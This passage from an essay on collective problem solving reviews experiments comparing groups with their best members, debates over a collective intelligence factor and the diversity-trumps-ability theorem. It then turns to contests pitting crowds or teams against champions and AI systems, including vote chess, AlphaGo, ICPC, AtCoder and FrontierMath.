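That larger study is also the best evidence so far on how much the task matters. Most earlier experiments used a single task, so when two produced conflicting results, nobody could tell whether the difference in tasks was the cause. In *The Task Space*, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 102 tasks from published research and described each one by 24 features. For 23 of them, they paid 121 trained online workers to answer questions about each task, such as whether it has an objectively correct answer and whether members can usefully split it into parts.

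They then chose 20 varied tasks and made easy, medium and hard versions of each. They recruited 1,231 people and randomly assigned 193 to work alone, 402 to work in groups of three and 636 to work in groups of six. Each person or group did five of the 20 tasks, at all three levels of difficulty. The 20 tasks, three difficulty levels and two group sizes gave 120 combinations in which to compare groups with individuals.

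Groups outperformed a random member of the nominal group in 19 of the 20 tasks and in 93% of the combinations. They outperformed the best member in only 5 tasks and 26% of the combinations. Group performance ranged from 60% better than the best individual's to three times worse.

| Result | Example tasks |
|---|---|
| Groups beat the best individual | Building words, recalling associations |
| Groups beat a random individual but not the best | Typing, assigning rooms |
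| Groups had no advantage | Whac-a-Mole, judging which way moving dots are heading |

Groups appeared better than their best members in word building but useless in Whac-a-Mole, so studying only one of these tasks would have been misleading. Making the task harder increased the groups' advantage over a random member in room assignment but reduced it in Whac-a-Mole. Whether six people did better than three also depended on the task.

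To test whether the 24 features could predict these results, Hu and her colleagues fitted a statistical model to 15 of the tasks and used it to predict the other five. The model's typical error in predicting the group's advantage over the best individual was 0.28, compared with 0.37 for a model that used a traditional classification of tasks into types. The traditional model did no better than always guessing the average.

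The most useful feature for predicting a group advantage was whether a task had an answer that people could show to be correct. It accounted for about 20% of the model's accuracy in predicting an advantage over the best individual, and about 15% in predicting one over a random individual. Groups did especially well at unscrambling words, where everyone can recognise a correct answer, and especially badly at moral reasoning, where no answer can be shown to be correct. Their advantage tended to be smaller when it was uncertain whether a solution would work, and larger when the work could be split up.

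The need for creative thinking was the second most useful feature, and it also favoured groups, but this depended on whether people could check the results. Building words from letters and writing advertisements both take some creativity, but groups beat the best individual only at building words, where anyone can check whether a word is real. A group can argue for a long time about whether an advertisement is appealing. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that combining different perspectives is inefficient and can cause conflict, even though people expect those perspectives to make groups good at ambiguous problems.

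This is compatible with the brainstorming research, in which groups produce fewer ideas than people working separately, because the benchmarks differ. Brainstorming researchers compare a group with the combined list of an equal number of people working alone, while Hu and her colleagues compared it with the list of the single best person. In a task of sorting foods into categories, their groups came up with 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Suppose six people working separately would each think of ten ideas, for a total of 30 after removing duplicates. A group that came up with 16 would beat the best individual by 60% but produce just over half as many ideas as the six would have separately.

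Some of the strong group advantages in the study are less impressive than they sound. In additive tasks such as listing ideas, six people have six times the labour of one, so we would expect them to beat the best individual among them. That advantage is a reason to use more people, but not a reason to have them talk to one another. The letters-to-numbers result is more informative, because separate attempts at those problems do not simply add up.

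The predictions are also less certain than the results. The model was trained on only 15 tasks and tested on five. Hu and her colleagues assigned people to tasks at random, but could not vary one feature of a task while keeping the rest the same, so tasks with checkable answers may share something else that helps groups. Still, the experiments on truth-wins problems and hidden rules also suggest that checkable answers help groups, and why.

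### What short experiments with strangers leave out

The participants in Hu's study were strangers from an online panel, doing short tasks that need almost no training. Unlike strangers, people who have worked together for years often know who is good at what, which should help them recognise the right person's answer, but they may also have a boss whom nobody wants to contradict. Experiments with strangers could therefore overestimate or underestimate what established teams can do. Groups of the same size also differ widely from one another.

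The best of three or six strangers is seldom exceptional, so a group that beats its best member might still lose to one of the best people in the world at that task. If a group loses to its best member, it would probably lose to an expert by more.

Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020), in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, came a little closer to studying experts. They asked people to identify animals in photographs from a national park in Mozambique, as volunteers do for a conservation project. Everyone first practised alone on about 50 pictures. Some saw a broad mix of animals, while others saw only antelopes, which are hard to tell apart. Everyone was then tested on antelopes, either alone or in pairs.

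Pairs were slower than individuals, and the lost time outweighed any benefit of having a partner. By the last part of the test, people with antelope training who worked alone had improved their accuracy at naming species by 40%, compared with 24% for pairs of trained people. Untrained people named species more accurately with a trained partner, but gained nothing from working with another untrained person.

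Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so a pair that disagreed about an antelope had no easy way to settle it. This fits the other evidence on checkable answers. But 50 photographs is very little training, and two experienced zoologists might settle the same disagreement at once by pointing to the shape of a horn.

All of these experiments also use tasks that one person can attempt alone, since otherwise there would be no individual result to compare with the group's. That excludes much of the work for which people form organisations. Designing, building and testing an airliner, for example, takes more knowledge and more hours than any one person has. For work like this, a group's advantage over its best member is practically unlimited, and small experiments cannot measure it.

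## What makes one group better than another

Two groups of the same size can perform very differently on the same task. Three well-known papers, all of which have serious critics, suggest that members' ability matters less than most people think, including employers who compete for the best graduates. One reported that a group's intelligence hardly depends on that of its members, another that too many stars make a team worse, and the oldest that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals.

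### A factor for groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists sum up this pattern with a single factor, general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether groups have a similar factor. They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Each group thought of uses for a brick, solved visual puzzles from an intelligence test, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a difficult text.

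To extract the factor, Woolley and her co-authors first calculated how strongly the scores on each pair of tasks correlated across the groups. Groups that solved more puzzles also tended to type better (a correlation of 0.50), while groups that were good at brainstorming were hardly better than others at typing (0.13). All ten correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.28. The researchers then put the five scores on the same scale and found the weighted sum that varied most from group to group. That sum is the first factor, which they called collective intelligence, or *c*.

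If every pair of tasks had the same correlation, *r*, the first factor's share of all the variation in *n* tasks would be

share = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

For five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, this gives 42%. The actual figure was 43% in the first study and 44% in the second, which had 152 groups. Intelligence tests for individuals typically give 30% to 50%.

These shares are less impressive than they sound. By the same formula, five unrelated tasks would give a first factor with 20% of the variation, because each task is a fifth of the total. Chance correlations raise the figure in small samples, and in the researchers' own comparison with random data, the cut-off for a real factor was about 28%. A stricter method, which excludes variation specific to a single task, reduced the shares to 31% and 35%. The tasks also contributed very unequally. In the first study, *c* correlated 0.86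 with the puzzles and 0.80 with typing, but only 0.38 with brainstorming.

Still, *c* predicted how well groups did at a new task, playing checkers against a computer. It correlated 0.52 with their results, compared with 0.18 for the members' average intelligence.

The paper became famous for its findings about which groups had a high *c*. Across both studies, *c* had a correlation of only 0.15 with members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Its correlation with members' average social sensitivity, which the researchers measured by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes, was 0.26. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to have a lower *c* (a correlation of −0.41 among the groups that wore badges recording who spoke). Groups with more women tended to have a higher *c*, largely because women did better on the eyes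 test.

The difference between 0.26 and 0.19 could easily be chance, so the comparison between social sensitivity and intelligence is closer than the paper's reputation suggests. Random assignment also makes groups differ less in average ability than individuals do. The average IQ of three random people has a standard deviation of 15 / √3, about 8.7 points, instead of 15. This range restriction lowers the correlation even if each IQ point matters just as much.

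In the second study, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33 among 63 people who did an architectural design task alone. Among groups doing the same task, the correlation with members' average intelligence was 0.18 and no longer statistically significant. Averaging could account for most of this drop. If group scores rose with average IQ at the same rate as individual scores rose with individual IQ, with the same scatter around the line, the correlation for groups of three would be about 0.20. The drop is therefore poor evidence that intelligence matters less in groups. Averaging narrows differences in social sensitivity in the same way, so it can't explain why social sensitivity correlated more strongly with group performance than intelligence did.

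### How much of it is the members' own intelligence

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, members' individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences in group intelligence (a correlation of about 0.9). Neither the number of women nor equal turn-taking made a difference.

Other critics doubted that a general factor existed. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed data from six samples and argued that the factor explained too little of the variation on too many of the tasks. They also suggested that individual members' effort and ability had inflated the correlations between tasks. One idle member can lower a group's scores on every task, which makes scores on unrelated tasks correlate. Unmotivated participants created a similar false pattern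 in Sorjonen's simulation. In a reply, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, maintained that the data did not support this explanation, but agreed that the measures needed to improve.

The largest body of evidence for *c* comes from its original proponents. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, which accounted for 44% of the variation. The best predictor of *c* was how well the members worked together, followed by their individual skill and then by the make-up of the group. That ranking probably understates the importance of skill. Skilled people may also find it easier to divide up work and choose a good strategy, so some of their contribution would count as good collaboration.

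Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies came from Woolley's own team, that only about half had been published, and that the analysis left out other researchers' work, most of which conflicts with its findings. Worryingly, by late 2019 every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every attempt by others had failed at least in part.

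Rowe and his co-authors ran their own test on 85 Australian students in 29 groups. Two factors, one covering puzzles, memory and brainstorming and the other covering vocabulary, fitted the scores better than a single factor. Social sensitivity, turn-taking and the proportion of women had no significant relationship with the groups' scores. Neither the single factor nor the two factors predicted how well groups ranked the equipment they would need to survive on the moon.

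This is weaker evidence against *c* than it looks. With only 29 groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so the correlation of 0.27 for social sensitivity fell short even though it was almost exactly what the original paper reported. The two-factor model fitted better than the single factor, but still poorly by the usual standards. The turn-taking result is more of a problem for the original claim, because groups that shared the talking less equally did slightly better, the opposite of the original finding.

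A newer experiment with pairs suggests that much of the dispute comes from differences in the tasks the groups did. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave 105 pairs three tests with definite right answers, including visual puzzles and trick questions that invite a wrong first answer. The partners' individual intelligence correlated at 0.65 with how well they did together. Both studies that report low correlations used a wider mix of tasks.

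| Study | What the groups did | Correlation with members' average IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues | Varied tasks, including typing and planning | 0.15 |
| Rowe and colleagues | Vocabulary, puzzles, memory and brainstorming | 0.24 |
| Rowe and colleagues | The puzzles alone | 0.69 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Three reasoning tests, in pairs | 0.65 |
| Bates and Gupta | Mostly items from intelligence tests | about 0.9 |

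The more a group's tasks resemble an intelligence test, the better members' IQs predict the result. This is partly because the high correlations come from giving individuals and groups similar tests, and people who are good at visual puzzles alone are likely to be good at them together. The low correlations can understate how much IQ matters, since tasks such as typing and planning a shopping trip require little reasoning.

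*c* and members' IQ seem about equally useful for predicting how groups perform on tasks outside the test. Rowe and colleagues cite an earlier review in which *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on other group tasks, and members' IQ at only 0.06. But the IQ figure came from five samples, and three older, broader meta-analyses of IQ and group performance average 0.28.

Social skill still matters on reasoning tasks. Among the pairs, social sensitivity predicted performance even after the researchers accounted for intelligence, confidence and personality, and they measured it with a different test from the much-criticised Reading the Mind in the Eyes. Equal turn-taking did not predict performance. About a third of the pairs did much better together than their individual scores suggested, and these partners shared the talking less equally than those in the weakest pairs. Blanchard and his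 co-authors think that the more competent partner may have taken the lead. This makes good sense in a pair that has to find a right answer, though it might not work in a larger group with a less clear task.

The proponents of *c* have moved towards a more complicated model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a dataset of the same size, also from 22 studies. They found a good fit for a model with a general factor and three factors under it: collective memory, attention and reasoning.

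### Too many stars

Even if able members help a team, it might be possible to have too many of them. In *The Too-Much-Talent Effect*, Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues (2014) first asked people how a company's performance would change as its share of top talent rose from 10% to 100%. On average, people expected it to keep improving. The researchers suspected this was wrong for teams whose members depend on one another, because stars would compete for status instead of cooperating. They cited research on hens in which putting too many dominant, highly productive birds together led to fighting and fewer eggs.

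They tested the idea on three sports. Football and basketball players depend heavily on their teammates, while a baseball player mostly bats or pitches alone. For each sport, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

performance = *a* + *b* × talent − *d* × talent²

where talent is the share of top players in the team. Such a curve reaches its peak when talent equals *b* / (2*d*), and their estimates of *b* and *d* put the peaks here:

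| Sport | Who counted as top talent | Average share of top talent | Peak of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (415 records of national teams) | Players at the clubs with the highest revenue | 7% | 54% |
| Basketball (297 team seasons) | Top third of players by estimated wins added | 34% | 44% |
| Baseball (300 team seasons) | Top third of players by wins above replacement, a similar measure | 34% | 83% |

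Swaab and his co-authors concluded that extra talent eventually harms football and basketball teams but not baseball teams. (The football curve describes the logarithm of a team's ranking points, but taking the logarithm does not move the peak.) In basketball, very talented teams also scored lower on a measure of coordination that combined passes leading to baskets, the percentage of shots scored and defensive rebounds. That measure partly reflects how well a team plays overall, since better teams score more of their shots.

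The problem is that an equation of this form always describes a parabola, and a parabola that rises and flattens has to come down again, even if the data don't. Suppose basketball teams win ten more games for each star they have up to five, and stay at 50 wins however many more they add. If there are equally many teams with each number of stars from zero to ten, the best-fitting parabola peaks at 52 wins with about eight stars and falls to 48 wins with ten. The parabola implies that a team with ten stars would do better with eight, although no team in the data did worse for having more stars.

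Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021) showed in *Never Too Much* that something like this had happened in basketball. They rebuilt the dataset and obtained much the same parabola, with a peak at 52% when they left out other influences on performance. Only 27 of the 297 team seasons lay beyond that peak. They then fitted one straight line to teams below a break point and another to teams above it. Evidence of harm would require the first line to rise and the second to fall, each by more than chance would explain. The first line rose, but the second was flat.

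Ten seasons might contain too few star-filled teams to reveal a decline, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 64 seasons and 1,417 records. The parabola again turned down, this time at 62% top talent, with only 13 records beyond the peak. The second straight line, which covers teams above the break point, now rose significantly. Along it, another ten percentage points of top talent was associated with a win rate about three percentage points higher, or two to three more wins in an 82-game season. In nearly all their analyses, a curve that flattens without turning down fitted better than the parabola.

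Football has had less scrutiny, but Gula and his co-authors describe basketball as the only sport in which anyone had shown the effect. The average share was 7%, so very few national teams can have been near the supposed peak of 54%.

Basketball therefore shows diminishing returns to talent, which are a reason to spend money differently but not to avoid talented people. If a fourth star would bring ten more wins and a fifth only two, a club with a limited budget might do better to hire a coach than the fifth star. But if the fifth star costs nothing, the club should still sign that player for the two extra wins.

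The data can't show what happens in a team made up entirely of stars, because no basketball team had more than 67% top talent, and a player only had to be in the top third of the league to count as top talent. "Estimated wins added" also comes from the same season as the team's results, so a team that had a good year for other reasons may look more talented than it was. Conflict over status may still harm some teams. Swaab and his co-authors cite a study of financial research teams in which a high proportion of high-status members could lower performance. But a team can have too many people who expect to be in charge without having too many who are good at the work.

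### Diversity against ability

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page made a stronger claim, proving a theorem that people often shorten to "diversity trumps ability".

In their model, a problem has a limited number of possible solutions, each with a value, and one of them is the best. A solver starts from any solution, looks for improvements and stops when he or she can find no more. A solver's ability is the average value of the solutions where he or she stops. A group works like a relay: each member continues from where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the solution further. The theorem assumes that:

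- no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point;
- from every solution except the best, at least one type of solver can find a better one;
- one type of solver has higher ability than all the others;
- the researchers draw solvers at random from a population in which the same type can come up again and again, and every type has some chance of being drawn.

Under these conditions, there is always some group size and some larger pool of candidates for which a randomly chosen group outperforms an equally large group of the pool's best individuals.

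For example, suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 40, 60, 80 and 100, and there are two types of solver, Anns and Bens.

| Starting value | Ann stops at | Ben stops at | Together they reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 95 | 75 | 100 |

In a pool of 500 Anns and 500 Bens, the ten best individuals are all Anns. They all get stuck at 80, so together they average 95, the same as one Ann. Ten people drawn at random include at least one of each type 99.8% of the time, and a group with both types always reaches 100.

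In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is trivial once the mathematical notation is stripped away, and that it has no bearing on real groups. The result follows almost immediately from the assumptions. The "high-ability" group consists of copies of a single solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. A large enough random group contains every type of solver, and by assumption they can always succeed together.

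Her description of the mathematics is right. But a short proof is not a fault in itself, and the theorem identifies a real danger. The best performers may all be good in the same way and get stuck in the same place. However, the theorem compares the random group with identical experts, not with a group of able people who think differently. A manager who can see that Ann gets stuck at 80 needs only one person like Ann and one like Ben, and has no reason to choose at random.

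The theorem also guarantees success only for some group size, which may be very large. Suppose 90% of the population are a third type, Cals, who never improve anything, and Anns and Bens make up 5% each. All the assumptions still hold, but ten people drawn at random now average about 82, well below the 95 of ten Anns, because most such groups lack an Ann, a Ben or both. A random group of 100 averages 99.8 and would beat 100 Anns. Drawing at random works better when more of the pool can contribute something.

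Hong and Page also ran a simulation that does not depend on the experts being identical. They placed 2,000 solutions around a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as 2, 7 and 11, and checked the solutions that many places ahead, moving whenever one was better. Groups of ten random solvers averaged about 94.5, compared with 92.6 for the ten best of the 1,320 possible solvers. The best solvers tended to have similar numbers, so they got stuck in similar places.

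Thompson argued that the random groups succeeded because of randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer (2019) replied, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, that they succeeded because their members used different methods, and that a random draw is just one way to get that variety. Singer has the better argument here, because ten copies of one randomly chosen solver would get stuck as easily as ten copies of the best.

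A more serious limitation is that the simulation leaves almost no room for expertise. Because the values are random, a solver can't use a good solution to predict the values next to it, and performance on one circle is a poor guide to performance on another. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues made the values vary more smoothly, so that being good at one problem carried over to similar ones. Groups of the best performers could then beat random groups. Medicine and engineering are much more like the smooth version, since what an engineer learns from one bridge helps with the next.

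The model also assumes that everybody recognises a better solution at once and passes it on without effort. But in the experiments on group problem solving, groups often reject or overlook a member's right answer when nobody can prove it.

### People who lift their teams

Most of this research compares whole groups, so it can't say which members made the difference. Ben Weidmann and David Deming found a way to do so in *Team Players* (2021). They first measured how well each person did alone on several kinds of task. Then they randomly assigned people to teams of three, and later to new teams with different partners. From the members' individual scores they predicted how well each team should do, and compared the prediction with the result:

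actual score − predicted score = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + luck

Each *t* is how much one member raises or lowers the team's score beyond what their own skill predicts. If a team with a predicted score of 50 gets 56, nobody can tell from that score which member raised it. But if Dana's teams keep beating their predictions while her partners change at random, the most likely explanation is that she is raising their scores.

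Some people consistently caused their teams to exceed the prediction, and Weidmann and Deming call them team players. They scored higher on the eyes test that Woolley and her co-authors had used, but did not differ noticeably from others in IQ, personality, education or gender. Weidmann and Deming then combined the eyes test and the team player effect into a single measure of social skill, and found that social skill improved team performance about as much as IQ did. The eyes test alone would predict team performance less well, because the combined measure includes the team player effect itself.

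Randomly reassigning people to teams and predicting each team's score from its members' individual skill gives better evidence for social skill than a correlation across fixed groups. Reassignment rules out the possibility that good team players simply end up with good partners, and the prediction accounts for how much a team's score depends on what its members can do alone.

The method is better at showing that team players exist than at identifying them. Suppose people's contributions have a standard deviation of two points and luck has a standard deviation of six. After one team, the other two members and luck together add an error of about 6.6 points to the estimate of Dana's contribution. After four teams the error is still 3.3 points, larger than the typical difference between people. An employer would need to watch someone in many teams before drawing a conclusion, and in most workplaces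 managers choose the teams, so the partners would not change at random.

Weidmann and Deming found some signs that team players get their teammates to try harder, which would reduce process losses from low motivation.

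## One exceptional player against many people

Public contests can show, at least roughly, how a group would do against one of the best people in the world, which laboratory experiments with strangers can't. Most happen only once and nobody controls the conditions, but the individual really is exceptional, and the group sometimes has hundreds of thousands of members.

### Chess by vote

In vote chess, a strong player faces a team whose members vote on each of their moves, and the team plays the move with the most votes. Garry Kasparov, Viswanathan Anand and Magnus Carlsen, who have all held the world title, have each played a game against "the World", a team anyone could join.

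| | Garry Kasparov, 1999 | Viswanathan Anand, 2024 | Magnus Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | over 50,000 | 68,969 | over 143,000 |
| Official advisers to the World | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Length | 62 moves in four months | 24 moves in 29 days | 32 moves in 46 days |
| Result | Kasparov won | Anand won | Draw |

Microsoft hosted Kasparov's game and allowed two days for each pair of moves: 12 hours for Kasparov, 12 for the advisers to write their recommendations, 18 for discussion and voting, and 6 to check the votes. The advisers were strong players aged 14 to 19. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, gathered the forum's suggestions into a tree of possible continuations, with refutations of the bad ones. Anyone who doubted a move could look up the argument for it, which made choosing a move more like a demonstrable task. Russian grandmasters also began sending ideas to her, and the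 World played every move she recommended from the 10th to the 50th. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game.

Later computer analysis of the endgame suggests that the World lost by following Krush's advice on turn 54. Another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would have saved the game. *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (Crowther, 2025) instead blames the defeat on voters who ignored the best advice at a key moment. Voters did reject Krush's move on turn 51, but the position was still a draw afterwards.

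Anand's game went faster, at a little over a day for each pair of moves. Green notes in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game* that Anand had studied Kasparov's experience. Anand steered the game into an unclear opening, and on move 14 the World made an obvious capture that allowed a crushing attack. The Spectator (2024) gives two stronger moves the World could have played instead.

Carlsen's game used Chess960 rules, which randomise the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns so that neither side can rely on memorised openings. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the World cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move, so only one player in nine voted on a typical turn. Voters had 24 hours for each move, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. At that pace, voting took 32 of the game's 46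 days, which left Carlsen about ten hours per move. He also won two tournaments during the first few weeks. The draw is therefore weak evidence of how the World would do against Carlsen at full effort.

The World came close to losing early. On move five, 35% of voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of winning. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, describes the voting in *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, which he wrote under the name Fischwitsch. He and others spent much of the game campaigning against a tempting pawn advance, partly with memes. The voters played it anyway on move 12, which Mattson called "tragic, but not game-ending". Carlsen was pleased at first but later decided the move was good, so the voters may have been right to overrule their coaches.

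For the team, a chess game is close to a conjunctive task, because one bad move can lose the game even if the others are good. If the team votes for a blunder on 3% of its moves, the chance of at least one blunder in 40 moves is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70%. Adding voters does not help if the same bad move tempts them all.

That seems to be what happened in late 2025, when 225,054 people playing as the World lost to Levy Rozman, a much weaker player than Carlsen. Rozman is an International Master, one rank below grandmaster. In *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, TarjeiJS describes how the World's two coaches lost control of the voting. On move 17 the voters pushed a pawn that the team had narrowly avoided pushing a move earlier, and on move 21 they fell into a trap. Mattson, who was coaching again, said the team discussion had not affected the voters'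 enthusiasm.

### Hidden help, and what one game can show

Chess programs may have affected all of these games. In 1999 the World used them openly, and one group of volunteers spread the analysis over many computers. But the programs of the time were no help in the final endgame, where the World went wrong. Kasparov also consulted two other players at times and read the World's public forum during the game.

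By 2024, free chess programs on an ordinary phone played far better than any human, and the voters had hours at home in which to use one. Most of Carlsen's opponents can't have done so, because 35% of them voted to give away a piece. But a few could have changed the result by posting a program's analysis in the forum as their own, so we can't tell how much of the World's draw was due to its members' own analysis.

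Even without outside help, one game is weak evidence of a team's strength. Suppose a team as strong as Carlsen would draw with him half the time, and a clearly weaker team 30% of the time. A draw would then multiply the odds that the team is his equal, rather than clearly weaker, by only about 1.7.

Anatoly Karpov beat a team of internet voters in 1996. Carlsen drew with Norwegian voters at age 11 and beat them as world champion in 2014, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Vs. The World Hits 100,000 Participants, Breaks All-Time Record*. Rensch, in *World Champ Draws Match vs World!*, describes a draw that Anand conceded as world champion while playing 19 other opponents at the same time. With the four games above, that makes five wins for the single player, three draws and no losses. These games are famous exhibitions, not a fair sample of vote chess, and the teams had different advisers and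 different amounts of time. Still, a very large crowd of mostly ordinary players with good advice can sometimes draw with a world champion, and there is no sign that bigger crowds do better.

### Five Go champions against AlphaGo

A vote among thousands of amateurs is a poor way to combine expertise. In May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, a much stronger group played the board game Go against AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind. The group consisted of five world champions: Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang. They sat together and could discuss every move.

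AlphaGo won in 254 moves. According to the International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going*, the five never had a chance, and playing five against one put more pressure on them. Chen said the format took a lot of coordination and was a new experience for him, since Go is normally an individual game. A team that had practised together might have played better.

Practice would probably not have closed the gap. The five had learned from much the same body of human play, so they were likely to overlook the same things, and extra players don't help with a problem that is beyond all of them. Shi described the games AlphaGo played against itself as unlike anything he had seen before, according to DeepMind's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017).

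The Elo rating system shows how much a group would have to gain from consultation to catch up with a far stronger opponent. It turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Here *D* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. For a player rated 700 points lower, *D*/400 is 1.75 and 10^1.75 is about 56, so the expected score is 1/57, or about 2%. If consulting with others adds 200 points to the player's rating, the gap shrinks to 500, 10^1.25 is about 18, and the expected score is 1/19, or about 5%.

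| Opponent's lead over each member | Expected score alone | Expected score if consulting adds 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 76% |
| 100 | 36% | 64% |
| 200 | 24% | 50% |
| 400 | 9% | 24% |
| 700 | 2% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1% |

The same 200 points turn a slight underdog into the favourite but barely help a group that is far behind. A group's success against a brilliant human therefore does not show that it would succeed against a much stronger opponent.

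The 200-point figure is only an assumption, and there seems to be no good measurement to replace it. Rensch guessed from earlier vote games that Chess.com's voters played at a rating above 2,650. If so, they were about 1,000 points better as a team than an average club player. But it is more useful to compare the team with its best members, and some of the people who vote or give advice in these games are very strong. The voters could have reached 2,650 mostly by following them. Measuring the value of consultation to within about 50 points would take well over a hundred games, and each exhibition game like these takes weeks.

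### Programming contests

Recent AI systems can be compared with teams on harder and more varied problems than a board game. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the leading programming competition for university students, who enter in teams of three. At the 2025 world finals in Baku, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. A judging system checks each program and accepts only perfect solutions, so members who disagree about an answer can submit it and find out. Groups usually do best on this kind of task.

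Teams that solve the same number of problems are ranked by total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted solution, plus 20 minutes for each rejected attempt at that problem. Google and OpenAI each ran an AI system on the same problems with the same five-hour limit.

| Entrant | Problems solved | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system | 12 | – |
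| St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 1,478 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 | 677 |
| University of Tokyo | 10 | 1,116 |

The human results come from the final scoreboard of the ICPC (2025). Google's results come from Lin and Cheng's *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2025), and OpenAI's come from The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

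The 139 teams, with about 417 students, also form a much larger nominal group. The scoreboard shows that together they solved 11 problems, one fewer than OpenAI's system. The St. Petersburg team alone solved all 11. No team solved Problem C, which asked for the fastest way to fill a set of reservoirs through a network of ducts, but Gemini solved it within half an hour.

The students could not solve Problem C in five hours while also working on 11 other problems, but some people could, since whoever set it needed a correct solution to judge the entries. A hundred experienced programmers with a month would probably have solved all 12. Contests of this kind compare a fast system with small teams under time pressure, so speed accounts for part of the result.

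It is also debatable whether the AI side was a single mind. Gemini ran several agents that proposed solutions, tested them and built on one another's attempts. OpenAI combined general-purpose models. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions. Neither Google's announcement nor The Decoder's reports give the computing cost, so we can't tell from them whether three students would have been cheaper.

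*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, by Ginsburg (2026), gives an idea of how much repeated attempts contribute. It tested AI models on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils who compete individually. A small model scored 130 out of 600 on the 2025 problems before special training and 291 after. When the same trained model could generate many solutions, evaluate them and refine the best, it scored 468, enough for a gold medal. The last 177 points came from extra computing rather than a better model. A larger system attempted the 2026 problems during the olympiad, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4, and the best human scored 498.27.

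Student teams have no 2026 result yet. The Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* announced the next world finals for November 2026, but the ICPC now lists them for April 2027.

The best individual programmers have meanwhile fallen well behind AI. At the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest that draws many of the world's strongest competitors, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that no human solved. It scored 8,300 points and the runner-up scored 4,300, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports. Even a nominal group of all the human finalists would have solved three problems at most. A year earlier, a human finished ahead of OpenAI's second-placed system in AtCoder's other division, where competitors spend ten hours looking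 for the best solution they can find instead of a provably correct one.

### Mathematicians against a model

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, organised a contest in 2025 that comes closer to testing teams of experts. The problems came from FrontierMath, the institute's own collection of 300 mathematics problems ranging from advanced undergraduate to research level. About forty people, a mix of outstanding undergraduates and specialists, competed at MIT in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write programs, but could not use generative AI or consult anyone outside the team.

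Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares them with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that was among the best at the time:

| | Share of the 23 problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| Best team | 26% |
| o4-mini | 22% |
| All eight teams pooled | 35% |

The model beat the average team by less than one problem and lost to the best team by one, so these scores are too close to show whether the model or the teams were better. It lost clearly to the pooled teams, but they had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. The model took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants surveyed afterwards reported spending an average of 40 minutes on their favourite one. No team had specialists in all four advanced fields the contest covered, so a team chosen for its range of expertise would probably have done better.

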